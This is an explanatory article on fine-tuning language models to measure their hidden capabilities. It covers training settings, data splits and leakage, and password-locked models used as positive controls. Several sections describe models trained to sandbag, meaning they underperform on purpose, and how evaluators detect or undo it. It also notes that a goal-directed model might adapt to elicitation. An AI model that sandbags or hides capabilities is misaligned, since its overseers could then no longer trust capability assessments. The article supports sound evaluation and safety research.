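# Fine-tuning to measure what a language model can do: choices, errors and reporting

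## What elicitation fine-tuning measures and how the score can mislead

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. To measure what the finished model can do, an evaluator normally gives it prompts and reports the share of answers that are right. In elicitation fine-tuning, the evaluator first trains the model a little further on the kind of task in question, then tests it on items that were not used in this extra training. The result is called the elicited score. The extra training is only for measurement, and the evaluator may well delete the trained model afterwards.

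Evaluators add fine-tuning because prompting can miss abilities, often for ordinary reasons. A model may not understand what form its answer should take, or it may refuse to answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, on free-response biology questions. The released version scored zero because it declined to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and added practice in biology, it exceeded the human expert baseline on the same questions. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds less ordinary causes. A model might imitate a human's performance when it could do better, or it might underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

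A better prompt sometimes fixes the problem, but nobody can try every prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well as prompted. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that supplies the capability itself, such as one that includes a French dictionary for a translation task, does not count as reasonable. On this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because the right prompt may be hard to find. Training replaces the search for a prompt with an automatic search over the weights. *The Elicitation Game* tested models trained to hide a capability behind a password, and fine-tuning recovered the capability better than the prompting methods did.

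Prompting may greatly understate what a model can do. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave small models hospital cases to diagnose. Gemma-3-1B got 21.9% right when tested directly, which is worse than guessing, and 42.3% after training. The higher score needs careful interpretation because the method trains on the test questions themselves, with the correct answer supplied for only one example. To check for overfitting, they trained on half of a mathematics test and scored on the other half. The two halves gave nearly the same results, but Wang and Heckel report no such check for the hospital cases.

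### One training run, step by step

A training example consists of a question $x$ and a reference answer $y$. The model reads the question and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so one can compute the probability it gives to the whole reference answer, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The loss on the example is

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

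With logarithms to base 2, an answer with probability 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, one with probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one with probability 1 has a loss of zero. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

To do that, the training program computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then takes a step the other way:

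$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \text{gradient}.$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, even in practical optimisers that rescale the gradient weight by weight. A rate that is too small leaves the model almost unchanged at the end of the run, while one that is too large makes the steps overshoot and can wreck abilities the model had before.

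The program normally averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step. One pass through the training set is called an epoch. With 1,000 examples and batches of 20, an epoch takes 50 steps, so five epochs take 250. A seed, which is a number chosen at the start, fixes the random parts of the run, such as the order of the examples. Full-weight training lets every weight change, while LoRA training keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. From time to time the program saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.

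A configuration is a set of values for the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and similar settings. The evaluator chooses between configurations, and between checkpoints, by scoring them on a validation set that is separate from the training set. The evaluator leaves a third set, the test set, unused until the choice is final, then uses it to produce the score. The training protocol is the whole procedure, from splitting the data to the final scoring.

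Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, followed this pattern on a large scale. For each of 61 models and each of 24 benchmarks (standard tests), they trained for five epochs at three learning rates (0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005). They kept the checkpoint that did best on validation data and scored it on the test set. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, none larger than 14 billion weights.

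All this describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a grader or an automatic check scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. SFT needs good examples that the model can imitate, and it may limit a model whose best method differs from the one in the examples. RL needs only a way to score answers, but it can't reinforce good answers if the model never produces any.

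### The quantity an evaluator wants to know

When a model is trained on a task and then tested on it, the score may reflect what the evaluator taught it rather than what it could already do. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting an ability already in the weights from teaching a new one, and they note that two models can start from the same score although only one has the latent ability. The amount of training needed helps distinguish the two cases. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information in a single example can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the ability is already there, while teaching takes orders of magnitude more. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to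 half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, which suggests elicitation because so few parameters seem unlikely to hold a new skill.

But for many safety questions, the evaluator does not need to know which of the two happened. Someone who downloads the weights and trains them for a weekend ends up with the ability either way. The effort required does matter, so the measure has to include a budget. Greenblatt and colleagues' notion of possessing a capability is narrower than this measure because it excludes whatever fine-tuning could easily add. Zhang and colleagues' "model potential", the performance a model can achieve after adaptation, is closer to it.

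Let $B$ be a stated budget of data, compute and skill, and let $C(B)$ be all the configurations, together with their training data and method, that someone with that budget could carry out. Let $S(c)$ be the score on fresh test items after one training run with configuration $c$. The evaluator wants

$$S^*(B) = \max_{c \in C(B)} \mathbb{E}[S(c)],$$

where the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over seeds and over the test items that happened to be drawn. In words, this is the best expected held-out score that any configuration within the budget can reach.

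$S^*$ depends on the budget $B$. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with machine-learning expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the means to collect specialised data and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, but without the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. Outside evaluators rarely have as much. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An evaluator may therefore be estimating $S^*$ for a well-resourced adversary while searching only the part of $C(B)$ that someone with far fewer resources could reach.

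Even a generous search covers a tiny part of $C(B)$. Suppose the evaluator tries twelve configurations, picks one on validation data (call it $\hat{c}$), trains it again from a new seed and scores the result on untouched test items. Because $\hat{c}$ is a member of $C(B)$, its expected score cannot exceed the maximum over $C(B)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[S(\hat{c})] \le S^*(B).$$

Equality holds only if the search found a best configuration, which the experiment cannot confirm. A clean experiment therefore gives a lower estimate of $S^*$, but only on average, so a single measured score can still land above $S^*$ by luck. With 400 test items and a true score near 50%, the standard error from the choice of items alone is 2.5 percentage points. Retraining from a new seed can also change the score. If the evaluator keeps the best run from the search, that run may really be better than its configuration's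 average, and "train several times, keep the best on validation" then has to count as one of the options within the budget.

Redwood Research uses the word elicitation differently, for a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model will do in deployment. The two uses are compatible, but getting from a lower estimate to an upper bound requires a further argument. For human misuse, the argument is that the evaluator's team has at least as much labour and skill as the people it stands in for. Methods also improve after the test, so METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggested adding a safety margin to cover gains from later enhancements by the developer or by outsiders who have stolen the weights.

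### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

Under-elicitation means that poor training or prompting produced a score below what the model could reach. One cause is a poor training configuration. Donoway and colleagues note that a model can end up predicting worse than before if, among other things, the learning rate is so large that training oscillates, or training runs well past the best stopping point. The choice of data also matters. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on four different collections of 1,000 worked solutions each, its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by over 16% depending on the collection. Someone who had tried only the worst collection would have had no reason to suspect that the score was too low. RL can also fail badly. When Wang and Heckel left out the first stage of their method on the hospital cases, a model learned to diagnose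 appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers and scored 25%.

Scores can also be too high when training and test are not kept separate. One cause is leakage, which is any route by which training gives the model information about particular test items. Another is using the test set to choose between configurations, which inflates the score even if no test item enters the training data. Suppose twenty configurations each have a true score of 50%, and the test has 100 items. Each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the twenty will be about 59% on average. Reporting that score would overstate the true score by about 9 points through chance alone. A model can also learn patterns in how a test is written, for instance that the longest option tends to be correct, and gain points that it would lose on a differently written test of the same skill.

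Results can differ widely between protocols. In an invented example, an evaluator gives one model 400 questions about computer network faults under three protocols.

| Protocol | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: one epoch at a single learning rate taken from another project | 140 of 400 | 35% |
| B: five epochs at three learning rates, choice made on validation data, one final test | 208 of 400 | 52% |
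| C: as B, with extra training questions from the website that also supplied the test | 244 of 400 | 61% |

Protocol A's learning rate may have been far too high or far too low. The marking could also be at fault. If the model answered 52% of the questions correctly but the marking program failed to parse about a third of its answers, the score would again be 35%. Protocol B's 52% is the most reliable of the three scores, but it is still only a lower estimate, and the best reachable score could be 53% or 75%.

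Protocol C's result has two possible explanations. The extra questions may have been good training material, in which case 61% is the better estimate and B under-elicited. The other explanation is that 75 of the test questions were among the extra ones and the model memorized them. A model that got all 75 right from memory, and 52% of the other 325, would score exactly 244 out of 400, or 61%. The totals fit both explanations, but rescoring without the shared questions could distinguish them.

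Suppose that the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that reaches 55%. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as a core part of developers' safety frameworks, with the assessments informing what the developer does next. If the true figure is 61% but protocol A gives a score below 55%, the developer releases the model without the safeguards. If the weights are downloadable, the release can't be undone. Safety evaluators therefore usually fear a score that is too low more than one that is too high, and with reason. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have found latent abilities in models, sometimes long after release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls it "extremely likely" that evaluations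 of the time would overlook important threats or under-elicit. It discusses giving evaluators advantages that attackers lack, such as access to fine-tuning, but this helps only as long as the weights stay secure.

A score that is too high also causes problems. If a model's real level is 52% but leakage raises its score to 61%, the developer delays a release or restricts a useful product unnecessarily, and people take the next warning less seriously.

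Errors in either direction distort comparisons between models, because differences in preparation can look like differences in ability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the lead shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. These models are now old, but the same problem can affect comparisons of newer ones.

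Unequal fine-tuning can also distort a safety evaluation. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and compared it with rival open models that they had not fine-tuned. They acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The error makes their conclusion more cautious, because it exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what was already available. If they had fine-tuned only the rivals, the release would have looked safer than it was.

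## Checking the training protocol on a model whose ability is known

A low elicited score may mean that the model can't do the task or that the protocol under-elicited it, and an evaluator can't tell which from the score alone. Chemists face the same problem when a test finds nothing, so they also run a positive control, which is the same test on a sample known to contain the substance. An evaluator can do this too, by applying the protocol to a model with a hidden ability of known size. If the protocol fails to elicit that ability, a low score on the model being evaluated is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

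Password-locked models, which do a task well only when a password appears in the prompt, suit this purpose. Such a model's score with the password serves as the ceiling, and its score without the password is the locked score. The evaluator then applies the protocol, never using the password, and works out how much of the difference came back:

$$\text{share of the gap recovered} = \frac{\text{elicited} - \text{locked}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{locked}}.$$

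In the invented example about network faults, protocol B gave 52%. Suppose the evaluator locks a similar model with a password, so that it scores 24% without the password and 64% with it. After training under protocol B, the locked model scores 54% without the password. The share recovered is (54 − 24) / (64 − 24) = 30/40, or 75%. Protocol B failed to recover a quarter of the gap, so the 52% on the real model is probably too low as well. Correcting the 52% upwards in proportion would assume that training recovers the same share of ability in both models, and nobody knows whether it does.

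The share is less precise when the gap is narrow. With 400 test items, the standard error is 2.5 points, which adds an error of about 6 percentage points to the share when the gap is 40 points and more than 60 when it is 4 points.

### The 2024 experiment

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models for this kind of test. Their models have about 7 billion weights and are now well out of date, but the experiment is still worth studying because it covers every stage from splitting the data to final scoring.

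To make a locked model, they trained a capable model to give good answers when the password was at the start and end of the prompt, and to copy a weaker model's answers otherwise. They did this for four main tasks.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Source of the bad answers | Good demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
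| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining the mistake in a faulty program | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference critiques by GPT-4 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

They split each task's problems four ways: 10% to train the weak model, 40% to lock the strong one, 30% for elicitation and 20% for scoring. For the programming task, this is roughly 380, 1,530, 1,150 and 770 problems. The locking and elicitation problems don't overlap. If they did, the model would already have trained on good and bad answers to the elicitation problems, which might have affected its response to elicitation.

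For elicitation, they trained all the weights with Lion, an optimiser that uses little enough memory to do this on a single GPU. The learning rate was $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the three tasks with long answers and $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for MMLU, with a linear warm-up and a weight decay of 0.01. They ran three seeds and scored the model's answers at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. They chose the number of epochs by test accuracy, which slightly inflates the results.

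On the tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration hundreds of times was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and going from 4 demonstrations to 512 added little. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers carry more information and are harder to memorise. Arithmetic supports this explanation, since the right letter out of four supplies at most 2 bits, whereas a worked solution has hundreds of tokens, each of which gives the model some information about how to answer.

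The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models performed better than Llama-7B but often far below their ceilings, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

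Good demonstrations can also fail if the model can't imitate them well. On the critique task, training on the reference critiques left performance far below the ceiling. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed nearly all of the gap. Evaluators of real models don't have such perfectly matched answers, so the result from the reference critiques is more realistic.

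Training on demonstrations from one part of a task usually unlocked the rest. After training on 512 solutions from a single area of mathematics, the model also recovered its performance in the other areas. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject but often worked even when each subject had its own password. This suggests that the training taught the model something general, such as "give correct answers", rather than unlocking each subject separately.

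They also tried RL. In the simplest version, called expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems, a program kept the 64 best answers, and the model trained on those. They repeated this 50 times. A second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), sampled two answers to each problem and trained the model to prefer the correct one. Expert iteration and repeated rounds of DPO recovered most of the hidden ability on programs and critiques. They did worse on mathematics because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves these problems, so there was little for RL to reinforce. A model that imitated a fixed random distribution over tokens left RL nothing to reinforce.

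A short round of SFT on middling demonstrations often gave RL a better starting point, and the model then reached high scores in fewer steps. The best point to stop SFT was earlier than an evaluator would choose from the validation score, so tuning the two stages separately may give a worse result than tuning them together.

These experiments took little compute. An SFT run took about one hour on one H100 GPU, and an RL run took about three. The whole project used about 4,000 GPU-hours for around 4,000 runs, but an evaluator checking only one protocol needs a handful of runs.

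### Larger models and a blind test

Later work used larger models and tasks in which the model uses tools, and it tested people who did not know which models had locks. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team prepared five models and another had to work out which ones were hiding abilities. Two of them were. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on hacking exercises. Both were made from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and imitated a related model with 8 billion weights. The second team classified one of the five models correctly without training the models, and two, including Cedar, with training.

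For each task, the team trained the model on one successful transcript, from a question that Claude Opus 4 consistently got right and the model under test consistently got wrong. Training ran for 64 epochs with a batch size of 1. The team set the learning rate by hand so that the model would master the training question about halfway through, using $4 \times 10^{-4}$ for Cedar and Oak. They saved checkpoints at 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs and kept the one with the largest gain on the evaluation itself, which inflates the scores somewhat.

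Taylor and colleagues also gave the same kind of training to the original Llama model, which had no lock. We can therefore compute the share recovered against two ceilings, the password score and the score of the trained original.

| Model and task | Locked | Trained | With password | Trained original | Share, password as ceiling | Share, trained original as ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
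| Cedar, reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 75% | 92% | 90% | 91% | 113% | 106% |
| Cedar, programming (BigCodeBench) | 44% | 53% | 48% | 50% | 225% | 150% |
| Cedar, hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 31% | 59% | 58% | 63% | 104% | 88% |
| Cedar, hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 37% | 54% | 45% | 55% | 213% | 94% |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 111% | 100% |
| Oak, hacking exercises (Intercode CTF) | 28% | 64% | 41% | 63% | 277% | 103% |

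With the password score as the ceiling, every share exceeds 100%, and Oak's is 277%. Oak scored only 41% with its password, while the original model scored 56% before any extra training, so the locking process had probably done some damage that the password did not reverse. Training repaired this damage and may also have improved the model further. The 277% therefore does not mean that Oak had almost three times the ability that its makers had hidden.

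The trained original is a better ceiling here, because an evaluator wants to estimate the best score that training can reach. Against that ceiling, five of the six shares lie between 88% and 106%, and the sixth is calculated from a gap of only 6 points. But this ceiling can also mislead, because a learning rate that damages every model would lower the scores of both the trained original and the locked model, and the share could still look good. The safest ceiling is the best score anyone has obtained from the model by any legitimate method.

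The tic-tac-toe result deserves little weight because the computer opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Two models with no lock improved on this task, Maple from 5% to 59% and Baobab from 28% to 98%. A task like this is a poor positive control because almost any training will appear to succeed.

Models that were not holding back also improved on other tasks, by up to 10 points. So a gain after training does not prove that a model was holding back, and the team kept a wrong verdict on Baobab partly because of such a gain. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues make the same distinction, having found underperformance easier to remove than to detect.

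Training on a neighbouring task was much less reliable. One demonstration of a science question raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points, but a demonstration of a reasoning puzzle raised Oak's puzzle score by 7 points and did not raise its hacking score. The second team, called the blue team, had trained Oak only on other tasks when its time ran out, and it judged Oak probably benign. The 64% in the table comes from work done after the game. Training the models not to refuse requests raised no scores and lowered most of them, although earlier studies had found it useful. An evaluator who can't get demonstrations of the task itself should therefore be wary of relying on the broad transfer in the 2024 results.

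### When fine-tuning matches another method, and when it fails

A second method of elicitation offers another check. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared fine-tuning with a method that leaves the weights alone and edits the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it reads a prompt. They recorded the activations on about 40 questions in both states, honest and underperforming. At each layer, the difference between the two averages gives a direction, $v$ (scaled to length 1). They then replaced the activation $h$ by

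$$h - (h^{\top}v)\,v + t^{*}v,$$

where $t^{*}$ is the average position along $v$ in the honest state. The first subtraction removes whatever position the activation had along that direction, and the last term puts in the honest one. They did this at no more than five layers, chosen by a search on training questions.

The tests covered eleven locked models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Each model answered 100 held-out school science questions, with three to six seeds per model. On average, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, depending on the model, and fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%. Random edits recovered almost nothing. The gaps were wide, from 77 to 98 points, so these percentages are much steadier than those for Cedar's programming score.

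When two such different methods reach the same score, that score is more likely to be near the model's full ability. Grafting is hard to use on a real model, though, because it needs examples of the model behaving honestly, and here the password provided those examples. A version without the password recovered only about 28% in a test of transfer from one task to another. Le and colleagues also list the settings they used to lock the models but not those they used to unlock them by fine-tuning, so other evaluators can't copy the protocol that worked so well.

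Fine-tuning did much worse in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026). The study used two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Fine-tuning had beaten prompting in that earlier study, but here prompting beat fine-tuning.

| Method | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
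| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39% | 21% |
| Full-weight fine-tuning | 28% | 18% |
| Small trained changes to selected attention heads | 52% | 52% |

The fine-tuning figures are averages over five trials, which varied widely (28% ± 17 for full-weight training of the base model). The model clearly had the ability, since five examples in the prompt brought out more of it than fine-tuning did. The last row is Niyigaba and colleagues' method, which trains a few numbers for each of a chosen set of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between positions in the text. It used the same number of demonstrations as the fine-tuning runs, so a shortage of demonstrations can't fully explain the low fine-tuning scores.

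The mismatch between training and test questions may partly explain the low score. Niyigaba and colleagues used 400 general-knowledge questions from MMLU for their demonstrations and for tuning their settings, whereas *The Elicitation Game* had locked its models on questions about hazardous knowledge. Oak's results show that training on a different task can work very badly. Whatever the cause, an evaluator using this protocol without a positive control would have reported 18% for a model that could score at least 52%. Reporting that a model was fine-tuned is therefore not enough to establish that a low score is close to the best it can achieve.

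### Are artificial locks too easy?

The usual objection to these experiments is that researchers add the locks with a short round of training, so another short round removes them. A model that fails without having been locked might need far more training. If so, a protocol could recover 100% of the gap on a locked model and still miss most of an ability that nobody had hidden on purpose.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with a toy task. They built small models, with 18 million weights, that applied a sequence of simple functions to four input digits. Some learned the task first and acquired the lock afterwards, as in the main experiments, while others had the lock from the start of training. The second group needed 2 to 4 times as much data to unlock to the same extent, but all of them eventually unlocked with a small number of demonstrations. So the objection is partly right, but a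 factor of 2 to 4 is modest when one demonstration had often been enough. We can only guess how far a result from such tiny models carries over to a language model.

They also trained locked models on the weak model's bad answers, which ought to teach nothing useful, and accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was much smaller than that of good demonstrations and can't account for the main results, but it suggests that almost any training can weaken some locks.

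Locked models may also be easy to unlock regardless of when the lock was added, because they were recently trained to do the task well when given the password. An ability that a model picked up incidentally from its original training data may be much harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary failures than about deliberate underperformance. RL has a further advantage in their set-up because the weak model had learned to imitate good answers and so occasionally produced one.

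The models of Le and colleagues are also unnatural because they score far below chance when locked. A gap of 98 points means that the locked model got at most 2% of the questions right, whereas guessing among four options gets about 25%. To score that low, the model must be working out the right answer and avoiding it, so training only has to reverse the last step. When a model lacks practice with a type of question or misunderstands what is being asked, its score gives no such evidence that it can work out the answer.

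Taylor and colleagues also worry about deliberate underperformance, and they warn against extrapolating their good results to models that reason about their situation or pursue goals of their own. Such a model might adapt to attempts at elicitation, which a trained reflex does not do. Some natural failures, however, are surely easier to overcome than these locks. If a model merely puts its answer in the wrong format, a few demonstrations should fix that.

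Locks also have no consistent order of difficulty, so a protocol can pass on one lock and fail on another that looks easier. Le and colleagues also tried a lock that alters the model's internal representations as well as its answers. Fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of the gap, although the model still performed well with the password. Niyigaba and colleagues found the opposite for one of the models they tested with the same kind of lock, the base model, where full-weight fine-tuning reached 58% with this lock and 28% with the plain lock.

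A failed control is much more informative than a passed one. If a protocol can't recover an ability that someone hid with a short round of training, we have little reason to trust its low scores elsewhere. A pass rules out gross mistakes, such as a learning rate far too small or a marking program that rejects correct answers, but it doesn't show that the protocol would find a deeply hidden ability. The test is stronger if it uses more than one kind of lock and closely matches the real evaluation in model size, task type, answer length and number of demonstrations. The evaluator should also give the locked model no more tuning than the real model will get, since a protocol that passes the control after fifty attempts may not work on the first attempt with the real one.

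A password lock cannot test for abilities that only further training would add. The password is a prompt, so the score with the password does not show how much training could add beyond what any prompt would bring out.

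## Dividing the data into training, validation and test sets

Each question used for training leaves one fewer for measuring the result, so an evaluator with a fixed number of questions has to decide how many to use for each purpose. The evaluator also has to decide which questions must go in the same set.

The evaluator uses the training set to update the weights, the validation set to make choices and the test set to compute the final score. Those choices include anything changed after seeing results, such as the wording of the prompt or the marking program. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) points out that data used to decide when to stop training are still development data. Likewise, an evaluator who changes the learning rate after seeing the test score has turned the test set into a second validation set, and needs new items for the final score.

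An evaluator who fixes every setting in advance, perhaps by copying them from a similar task, does not need a validation set and can divide all the data between training and testing. This leaves more data for both but risks under-elicitation, because the copied settings may not suit the new task.

### Making a small benchmark go further

A score near 50% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points with 60 test items, 4.6 with 120 and 2.9 with 300. Halving the error takes four times as many items. If answers are long, a few demonstrations may be enough for training, as they were for Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models, and most of the items can go to the test set. Multiple-choice tasks may need a few hundred training items, and many specialised benchmarks are too small to set aside that many.

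Cross-validation partly solves this problem by using each item for both training and testing, in different runs. With 600 items, for example, the evaluator divides them into five folds of 120, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this from the original model until each fold has been the test set once. Every item gets a score from a model that did not train on it. The standard error falls from 4.6 points to about 2, but the evaluator has to train the model five times instead of once.

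Choosing a configuration multiplies the cost. With twelve configurations, a single three-way split takes twelve runs. If each of the five rounds sets aside one of its four remaining folds for validation, the total is 60. The most thorough version, nested cross-validation, runs a complete inner cross-validation for every configuration within each outer round, then retrains the winner. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ configurations, this takes

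$$K_o\,(K_i\,m + 1)$$

runs, or 5 × (4 × 12 + 1) = 245 in the example. That may be affordable for a small model and a short run, but rarely for a large model trained with RL.

The result is an average over five trained models, which suits elicitation because the evaluator wants an expected score rather than a model to keep. The error of about 2 points is somewhat too small because the five training sets overlap, so the fold scores are not independent. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked the usual way of computing a 95% interval from fold scores on 2,047 tabular datasets and found that the intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time. It is unknown whether the shortfall is as large for language models.

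### Items that belong together

Many benchmarks contain several items from one source. A reading test may have five questions about each passage, and a programming test may include many tasks from one codebase. Problems from the same contest, questions generated from the same template and two questions about the same fact are also related. If some related items are in the training set and others are in the test set, the model is trained on part of the material it is tested on. A grouped split prevents this by assigning all items from a source to the same set.

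Take 600 items from 120 sources, five from each, and divide them into 360 for training, 120 for validation and 120 for testing. Under a random split, a test item has four siblings among the other 599 items, of which 239 are outside the training set. The probability that all four siblings are among those 239 is

$$\frac{239}{599}\cdot\frac{238}{598}\cdot\frac{237}{597}\cdot\frac{236}{596}\approx 0.025.$$

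If the evaluator splits the items at random, about 117 of the 120 test items (97.5%) share a source with at least one training item. If the evaluator instead assigns whole sources, with 72 for training, 24 for validation and 24 for testing, the set sizes stay the same and no test item shares a source with a training item.

| Split of the 600 items | Training items | Test items with a sibling in training |
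|---|---|---|
| Random, small training set | 60 | about 41 of 120 |
| Random, three-way | 360 | about 117 of 120 |
| Random, one round of five-fold cross-validation | 480 | nearly all 120 |
| By source | 360 | 0 of 120 |

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, uses the same kind of count and calls it the leakage rate. Many of the images are near-duplicates, and a random split would have a leakage rate of 75%.

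The effect on the score depends on how much a sibling helps. If a model gets 50% on items from new sources and 70% on items with a sibling in training, the random split gives 69.5% and the grouped split 50%. Differences in real studies can be about this large. *JavaVulBench* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on finding security flaws in Java code, using F1, which combines missed flaws and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. UniXcoder's score fell from 0.446 under a random split to 0.298 when training and test code came from different projects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) found falls of 16–28% when related repositories stayed on the same side of the split.

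Models that memorise more easily gain more from a bad split, so a bad split can also change how systems compare. In *Lightweight Person-Place Relation Extraction from Historical Newspapers* (2026), splitting documents across folds inflated the score of a simple linear classifier by 15 percentage points and that of a tree-based one by 37. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) audited a dataset in which eight language models had summarised the same sentences in emojis. Splitting it row by row raised scores by only 3.1 points but changed which system came first.

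Items can be related in more than one way. *Gate AI* (2026) merges linked groups, so if A and B share one key, and B and C share another, all three go to the same side of the split. Merging can produce very large groups, and some sources are already large. In one dataset in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a single repository supplied nearly half of the tasks, so the split divided that repository and kept every other one whole. Of the 109 held-out code-writing tasks, 47 came from the divided repository and 62 from repositories absent from training. Reporting separate scores for the two sets would show how much familiarity with a codebase helps.

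Related items also make a test less precise than its size suggests. If every source has $k$ test items, and the correlation between results on two items from one source is $\rho$, then the variance of the average score is larger by the factor

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With five items per source and a correlation of 0.25 between items from the same source, the variance of the test score doubles. The 120 test items are then equivalent to 60 independent ones, and the standard error is 6.5 points rather than 4.6. If items from the same source were perfectly correlated, the 120 items would be equivalent to only 24, one for each source. Cross-validation by source helps because it tests the model on all 120 sources in the dataset instead of only 24.

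### Random, grouped, by topic, by difficulty or by date

Keeping all of a project's data in the same set removes leakage, but it also makes the task harder because the test projects differ from those used in training. Each way of splitting the data measures performance under different conditions, so the evaluator should choose the one that matches the claim they want to make.

| Split | What the score estimates |
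|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy on more items from sources the model has trained on |
| Grouped by source | Accuracy on new sources of the same kind |
| By topic | Accuracy on a subject with no training data of its own |
| By difficulty | Accuracy on hard items after training on easier ones |
| By date | Accuracy on items written later than the training items |

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) compared several splits with the same model and data. The model predicted how soon programmers would remove a line of code. Its concordance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 when the split was by file, about 0.75 by commit (a batch of changes made together) and 0.72 when the model had to predict forward in time. A split by repository gave the lowest figures, but they measure transfer to unseen projects, which was not the aim, so the harshest split is not automatically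 the most accurate.

A grouped split is usually the right choice for estimating the best score within a budget. Someone who wants to misuse a model can often find training material on the topic, but won't have the passages or codebases in the evaluator's test. A random split would inflate the score by making the model familiar with those sources, which such a person couldn't do. A split by topic can make the score too low because it withholds material that the person could get. It makes sense when no training data exist for the topic or the evaluator isn't allowed to handle them, but a low score under this split is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, as Taylor and colleagues' results for Oak showed.

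Splitting the data by difficulty suits tasks whose hardest problems nobody can solve well enough to write demonstrations for. The evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model under test. If "hard" items are those the model failed on one attempt, they will include some it usually gets right, so its score on them will rise on the next attempt even without training.

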